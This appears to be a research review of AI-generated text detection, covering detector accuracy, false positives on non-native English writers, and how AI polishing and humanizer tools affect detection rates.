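In November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues reported in *Frontier models need only one text* that the best detectors were doing well, which they would not be if the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text had become small. They tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. They also gave the documents to general-purpose AI models, one at a time, with a fixed prompt asking whether a person or an AI had written the prose. The models had no web access and no reference texts.

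Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of the fully AI-generated texts, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97.3%. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini one. The gap between these rates implies a TV of roughly 0.97 or more for this collection, which puts the AUROC ceiling above 0.999.

General-purpose models were poor detectors until recently, but they have improved at detection as well as at writing. On a sample of 860 documents, average accuracy at judging the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o (2024) to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026). Across 61 models, accuracy at judging both the prose and the ideas correlated at 0.94 with an index of general capability.

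There are two reasons to be careful with the near-zero false positive rates. One co-author works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, which make the two systems with the fewest false flags. Desai and colleagues also excluded 2,002 human documents from that count, including everything not in English, because they suspected machine translation had contaminated some of it. With those documents included, the rates are still very low, at about 0.1% for Pangram and 0.3% for Gemini.

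The models flagged newer texts more often. Of 812 news articles published after the models' release and labelled human by Pangram, Gemini flagged 0.5%, and some other leading models flagged up to 5%. Nobody has verified who wrote these articles, so some flags may be correct. Accuracy was also lower on AI-edited text, at 81% for Gemini. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on this text because Pangram defines it differently. The corpus also seems to contain little text written specifically to evade a detector.

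Other recent work supports the view that the total variation (TV) between human and AI text is often large even where general detectors fail. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, OpenAI's 2019 detector caught almost none of the AI-rewritten abstracts, but new detectors trained on text from the same model version caught a median of 99.9%. Both the old and new detectors use RoBERTa, so the main difference is the training data. Even a detector that only registers which words occur in each sentence reached 92.9%. Detection worsened as the model versions used for training and testing diverged, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between their distance and the detection rate. Sadasivan et al.'s ceiling therefore cannot explain the old detector's failure on these abstracts.

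Detectors can pick up differences that people miss. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), researchers found it difficult to tell AI-written sentences from human ones in scientific abstracts, but a detector trained on the same kind of text separated them almost perfectly when judging one sentence at a time.

Social media replies are harder to classify. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), classifiers recognised replies from nine open models with 70% to 80% accuracy. If half of the replies in the test were AI-written, this implies a total variation distance of at least 0.4 to 0.6 between human and AI replies. That is far from zero, but the classifiers made too many mistakes to justify accusing someone on the basis of one reply.

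### Why chatbots did not converge on human writing

Anand and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Developers first train a base model to predict text, much of it written by people, then post-train it to give the kind of helpful, well-organised answers that human raters prefer. The second stage doesn't reward the model for writing like a typical person.

To isolate the effect of post-training, Anand and colleagues gave base models and their post-trained versions the same openings of human texts, in five genres from news to fiction. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. They also checked the continuations for word-for-word matches with a large collection of texts from before 2023. In all five genres, the human continuations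 overlapped with the collection most, followed by the base models' and then the post-trained models'.

Sadasivan and colleagues' assumption may therefore be right about base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, and wrong about finished chatbots. However, the 9.2% is weaker evidence about base models than it appears, because Pangram may not have learned to recognise them. OpenAI's detector recognised text from GPT-2, itself a base model, with about 95% accuracy.

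A large TV does not contradict the theorem, which only describes what follows when TV is small. TV could also fall, because the style that makes chatbots detectable is not essential to them. When Anand and colleagues suppressed one component of the models' internal activity, Pangram's detection rate dropped by 73 to 98 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models they tested.

TV can also be much smaller for some writers than for people in general. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, objected that Sadasivan and colleagues had assumed a single "monolithic" distribution of human writing, but the theorem also applies if H is the writing of one person or one group. This variation between writers makes false positives hard to rule out, because a developer can sample a model's output at will, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse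 Student Populations* (2026) points out, but not the writing of every kind of person. If the TV between one group's writing and a model's output is 0.5, any detector that catches 97% of that output must wrongly flag at least 47% of the group's texts.

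## False accusations against non-native English writers

A detector can have a low false positive rate overall and still flag much of one group's writing. Non-native English writers are the best-known example, largely because of one small experiment. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, a standard English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders (usually aged 13 or 14). The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT cannot have written them. The American essays came from a public dataset for research on automated scoring.

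On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. A teacher who ran all seven and treated any flag as suspicious would have suspected nearly every TOEFL writer.

The detector that Liang and colleagues list as "OpenAI" is the GPT-2 detector of 2019, which they used through a public demo page. It is not the AI Text Classifier, which OpenAI was also offering that month. According to Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, the best of the seven detectors flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, so the GPT-2 detector must have flagged at least that share.

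### Vocabulary and perplexity

Liang and colleagues attribute the false accusations to the smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar that people tend to use when writing in a second language. These make text more predictable, which lowers its perplexity, and many detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues also compared the abstracts of 1,574 accepted papers from a machine learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review scores, though the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.03).

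When ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with word choices closer to a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%, and only one essay was flagged by all seven detectors. When ChatGPT simplified the word choices in the American essays to resemble a non-native speaker's, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

The TOEFL result is the stronger evidence. ChatGPT rewrote both sets of essays, so some of the new flags on the American essays may have been correct detections of its wording. That can't explain why flags became rarer on the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT rewrote them.

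Rewording also helped AI-written text evade detection. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays and then revise them in more literary language. The highest detection rate among the detectors tested fell from 100% to 13%.

The samples were small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledged, but chance can hardly explain a gap of 56 percentage points. The choice of groups is a bigger problem, because the writers differed in age, task and probably schooling as well as in native language, and the non-native essays all came from one Chinese website. Al Ali and colleagues found that misspelt words raise a text's measured surprise, so spelling mistakes by American 13-year-olds could account for part of the difference. Adult native speakers taking the same test would have made a fairer comparison.

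Most of the seven detectors also relied on GPT-2, and Liang and colleagues said that newer detectors might behave differently. I therefore think the 61% is a fair estimate for those tools on those essays but a poor guide to detectors in general.

### The same essays, and Czech ones

Al Ali and colleagues ran Liang's essays through Plagramme, a current commercial detector whose maker gave them access. It wrongly flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. This is much better than the 2023 results, but the error rate on TOEFL essays is still too high for a school to use the detector.

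Low perplexity doesn't seem to be the cause this time. Al Ali and colleagues measured each text's entropy, the logarithm of its perplexity, and found almost no correlation with Plagramme's scores. They did not identify another cause.

In their main experiment, Al Ali and colleagues compared 450 Czech essays by people who had studied the language for at least two years with 450 essays of similar length by native-speaking schoolchildren. The non-native essays had higher entropy, 3.48 against 3.19. Limited vocabulary lowers entropy and grammatical mistakes raise it, and they think the mistakes have the larger effect in Czech because its word endings are so complex. Liang's explanation may therefore be right for English but not for every language.

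Plagramme flagged 2% of the non-native Czech essays and 1% of the native ones, a difference that was not significant. Two detectors that Al Ali and colleagues trained also showed no consistent bias, though one, a Czech relative of the GPT-2 detector, was unusable for both groups. Even its improved version flagged 33% of the non-native essays and 38% of the native ones.

An earlier version of that detector flagged 28% of essays by native speakers and 48% of those by non-native speakers, apparently because of a formatting difference. The native speakers' essays contained an invisible character, the non-breaking space, which the detector seemed to associate with human writing. When Al Ali and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary space, the detector flagged 58% of the native speakers' essays. Anyone comparing essays from different archives could mistake such a formatting difference for bias.

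### Tests with more comparable writers

A standardised test avoids much of this trouble, because everyone answers the same questions under the same conditions. Yang Jiang, a researcher at the testing organisation ETS, and her colleagues built detectors for the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, and compared how they performed on native and non-native speakers. The detectors identified ChatGPT's essays with close to 100% accuracy, which makes a gap between the two groups as large as Liang's unlikely. If half of the test essays were human and non-native speakers wrote half of those, a false positive rate of 61% for non-native speakers would by itself lower overall accuracy to about 85%.

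This success may not carry over to ordinary coursework. Hao (2026) points out in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that a testing organisation knows its questions in advance and has a large supply of genuine answers. It can therefore train a detector on the kind of writing it will check and measure the false positive rate among its own test takers. A university that buys a general detector usually can't do either.

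Li and Wan's *Who Writes What* (2025) compared detectors' accuracy across finer levels of proficiency. It used 5,138 essays by 2,569 students, mostly Asian learners of English, on two set topics, part-time jobs and smoking in restaurants. Twelve language models wrote matching essays while imitating students of the same backgrounds. Proficiency affected the accuracy of all ten detectors, including both sizes of the GPT-2 detector, but usually not in the direction Liang's result would suggest. Binoculars was right on 95% of texts at the lowest proficiency level and 90% of those by native speakers. The figures were 65% and 55% for the smaller GPT-2 detector, and 54% and 52% for the larger one.

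These figures are weak evidence about false accusations because Li and Wan's accuracy measure combines human and AI texts, with twelve AI texts for every human one. A detector whose false positive rate for one group rose from 5% to 61% would lose only about four percentage points of accuracy. The lower scores for native speakers probably mean that AI essays imitating native speakers were harder to catch. The native-speaker group was also small, at 73 people.

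### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

The most reassuring evidence comes from 7,462 real applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025, each with about five essays of 250 to 500 words. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) treated every detector flag in the first three years as false, because the 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release. The detectors are unlikely to have trained on these essays, since applications are confidential.

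The table gives the range of yearly false positive rates for those three years. GPTZero, which gave the researchers free access, also attaches a confidence level to each label.

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.5% to 1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0% to 1.6% | 4.7% to 6.8% |
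| Pangram "AI" | 0.0% to 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% to 2.8% | 6.3% to 11.9% |

An admissions office that counted only "AI" labels would have wrongly suspected very few applicants. If it had also counted "mixed" labels, Pangram's results would have led it to suspect about one applicant in eight in the worst year. The rates are higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant had several essays, any of which could be wrongly flagged.

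Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who took an English test such as the TOEFL. They report this in a footnote without rates by group, but the overall figures limit how large a difference could be. About a fifth of all applicants submitted language test scores. If that share held in 2022, and all of that year's high-confidence GPTZero flags were on these applicants' essays, the detector would have flagged about 1.4% of their essays.

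This result shows that a detector can treat at least some non-native writers fairly, but it may not hold for beginners, because people applying to a competitive American master's programme write better English than most learners. Desai and colleagues' finding of almost no false flags on English documents is consistent with this, though they did not break it down by the writer's native language.

### A review that repeats the old figure

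A 2026 review by Ndacyayisenga, Kidega and Can, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, seems to contradict all this. They report that detectors wrongly flagged a median of 55.7% of writing by non-native English speakers and 3.2% of writing by native speakers. They attribute the figures to six experimental studies and conclude that a non-native medical student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation.

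I don't think this adds much to Liang's result. Ndacyayisenga and colleagues never identify the six studies, and elsewhere in the review they count only three experiments. Their reference list includes only one comparison of detectors on native and non-native writing, Liang's, which used no essays by medical students. The top of their reported range, 61.3%, is the same as the average that Al Ali and colleagues quote from Liang's study. The six studies may exist, but nobody can check whether they used new essays or newer detectors without knowing which studies they are.

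Vendors have an interest in the results of their own tests. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, evaluated it on documents of at least 300 words and reports no significant bias against English learners when a submission meets its minimum length. Turnitin also found more false positives in shorter samples, so a short answer in a language class may be more likely to be wrongly flagged than a full essay.

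### Training on the mistakes

The better results since 2023 are partly due to how companies now train detectors. GPTZero and Pangram are both trained on very large collections of human texts, each paired with a "mirror", an AI text made to match it, according to Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. OpenAI had done something similar for its 2023 classifier by having models answer the same prompts as people.

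Pangram also trains its detector on the detector's own mistakes. After an initial round of training, the company runs the detector over a large body of human writing and collects the texts it wrongly flags. It then has language models write a counterpart to each text and retrains the detector on both versions, correctly labelled.

If the first version of the detector flags a learner's essay about part-time jobs because its sentences are short and its words common, its developers add the essay to the training data, labeled as human, along with an AI-written essay on the same subject. The detector then can't separate the two by topic, and simple English now appears under the human label, so it has to use some other difference. Ordinary training on a random sample of human text is less effective because the sample contains few of the cases that the detector gets wrong.

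The method can correct only the kinds of mistakes that the search finds. If the collection contains little writing by a group such as Vietnamese secondary school students, the detector may keep misclassifying their work without the company noticing. The low rates for admissions essays fit this account of why detectors improved, but Isley and colleagues did not test which part of the training was responsible.

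### When a writer polishes with AI

In Liang's experiment, a non-native writer could avoid being wrongly flagged by having ChatGPT improve the vocabulary. Doing this can now get the writing flagged, because detectors have become much better at recognising chatbots' wording.

Saha and colleagues studied this with peer reviews, the reports in which researchers judge each other's papers. Some conferences let reviewers use AI to polish a review but not to write it. Saha's team took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models improve the grammar, flow and clarity while keeping the structure and meaning. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI", and GPTZero 3.4%. The rates for the originals were zero and 1%, though both detectors may have been trained on these public reviews.

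The NeurIPS conference had over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had used AI to polish their reviews, as some other conferences allow, a 3% false-positive rate would have meant about 2,250 wrongly flagged reviews. Translation with a language model led to similar rates, which matters to people who draft in their first language, but light corrections in the style of Grammarly, a writing assistant, did not.

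In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash refine 306 abstracts of papers from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%, though neither had flagged any of the originals.

The instructions given to the models probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content, and they discarded any review that grew by more than a quarter. Karr and colleagues asked for better prose that sounded more human, required at least some changes, and did not limit the model to correcting grammar. Their paper calls the refined abstracts lightly edited, which may understate how much the model rewrote. They also counted any score above 0.5 as a flag, while Saha's 3% leaves out reviews labelled "mixed".

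A detector's score also depends on which chatbot a writer uses. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, found that GPTZero gave abstracts an average AI probability of 56% after Gemini enhanced them and 20% after ChatGPT did.

A flag also doesn't reliably separate honest writers from dishonest ones. When Karr and colleagues put their AI texts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors, Pangram and GPTZero flagged 4% or less of them. Someone who has a chatbot write the whole text and then disguises it would be less likely to be flagged than someone who openly uses one to polish their own draft.

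### Is a flag on polished text an error?

A dispute over letters to a dermatology journal shows how hard it is to separate bias against non-native writers from the effect of AI polishing. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, defend an earlier study in which they and others compared letters by American authors with letters from China, Korea and Japan. Detectors flagged 75% to 85% of the AI-polished letters, whatever the authors' language background.

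Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, object that an American address doesn't make someone a native speaker. Detectors classed nearly all the unpolished letters as human, but gave fewer high-confidence "human" labels to those by Asian authors, which suggests to Du and Koga that some of the old bias remains.

A detector that treats all polished text alike can still flag non-native writers more often, because they have more reason to polish their writing. In the 2025 admissions cycle that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Because the two groups had similar false positive rates before ChatGPT, most of this gap probably reflects a real difference in AI use. But GPTZero's "AI written" label includes text that a person wrote and an AI rewrote, so the figures don't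 separate applicants who had an AI write their essays from those who had it rework their own.

By GPTZero's definition, then, a flag on a thoroughly rewritten essay is correct. Saha and colleagues count a flag on a polished review as a false positive because the rules they study permit polishing. Under a complete ban on AI, the same flag would identify a violation. The master's programme had such a ban, so an applicant who used AI only to improve their English had still broken its rules.

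Du and Koga would rather judge whether the content is correct and clear than ask which tool polished it. That seems reasonable for a scientific letter, where readers mainly care about the findings, but it is less convincing for a language exam, where the examiner is assessing the wording itself.

I think a flag on polished text can be right about the wording but still be poor evidence of who did the thinking. Karr and colleagues likewise recommend that schools look at drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation before punishing anyone.

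Hao knows of no generally reliable way to identify text of mixed origin. Exams with a few fixed questions are a partial exception, because an examiner can generate a pool of AI essays, say, 200 per question, and look for large overlaps with a candidate's answer. Testing software can also record keystrokes, which are useful because people composing a text pause, go back and revise in ways that people copying a finished one usually don't.
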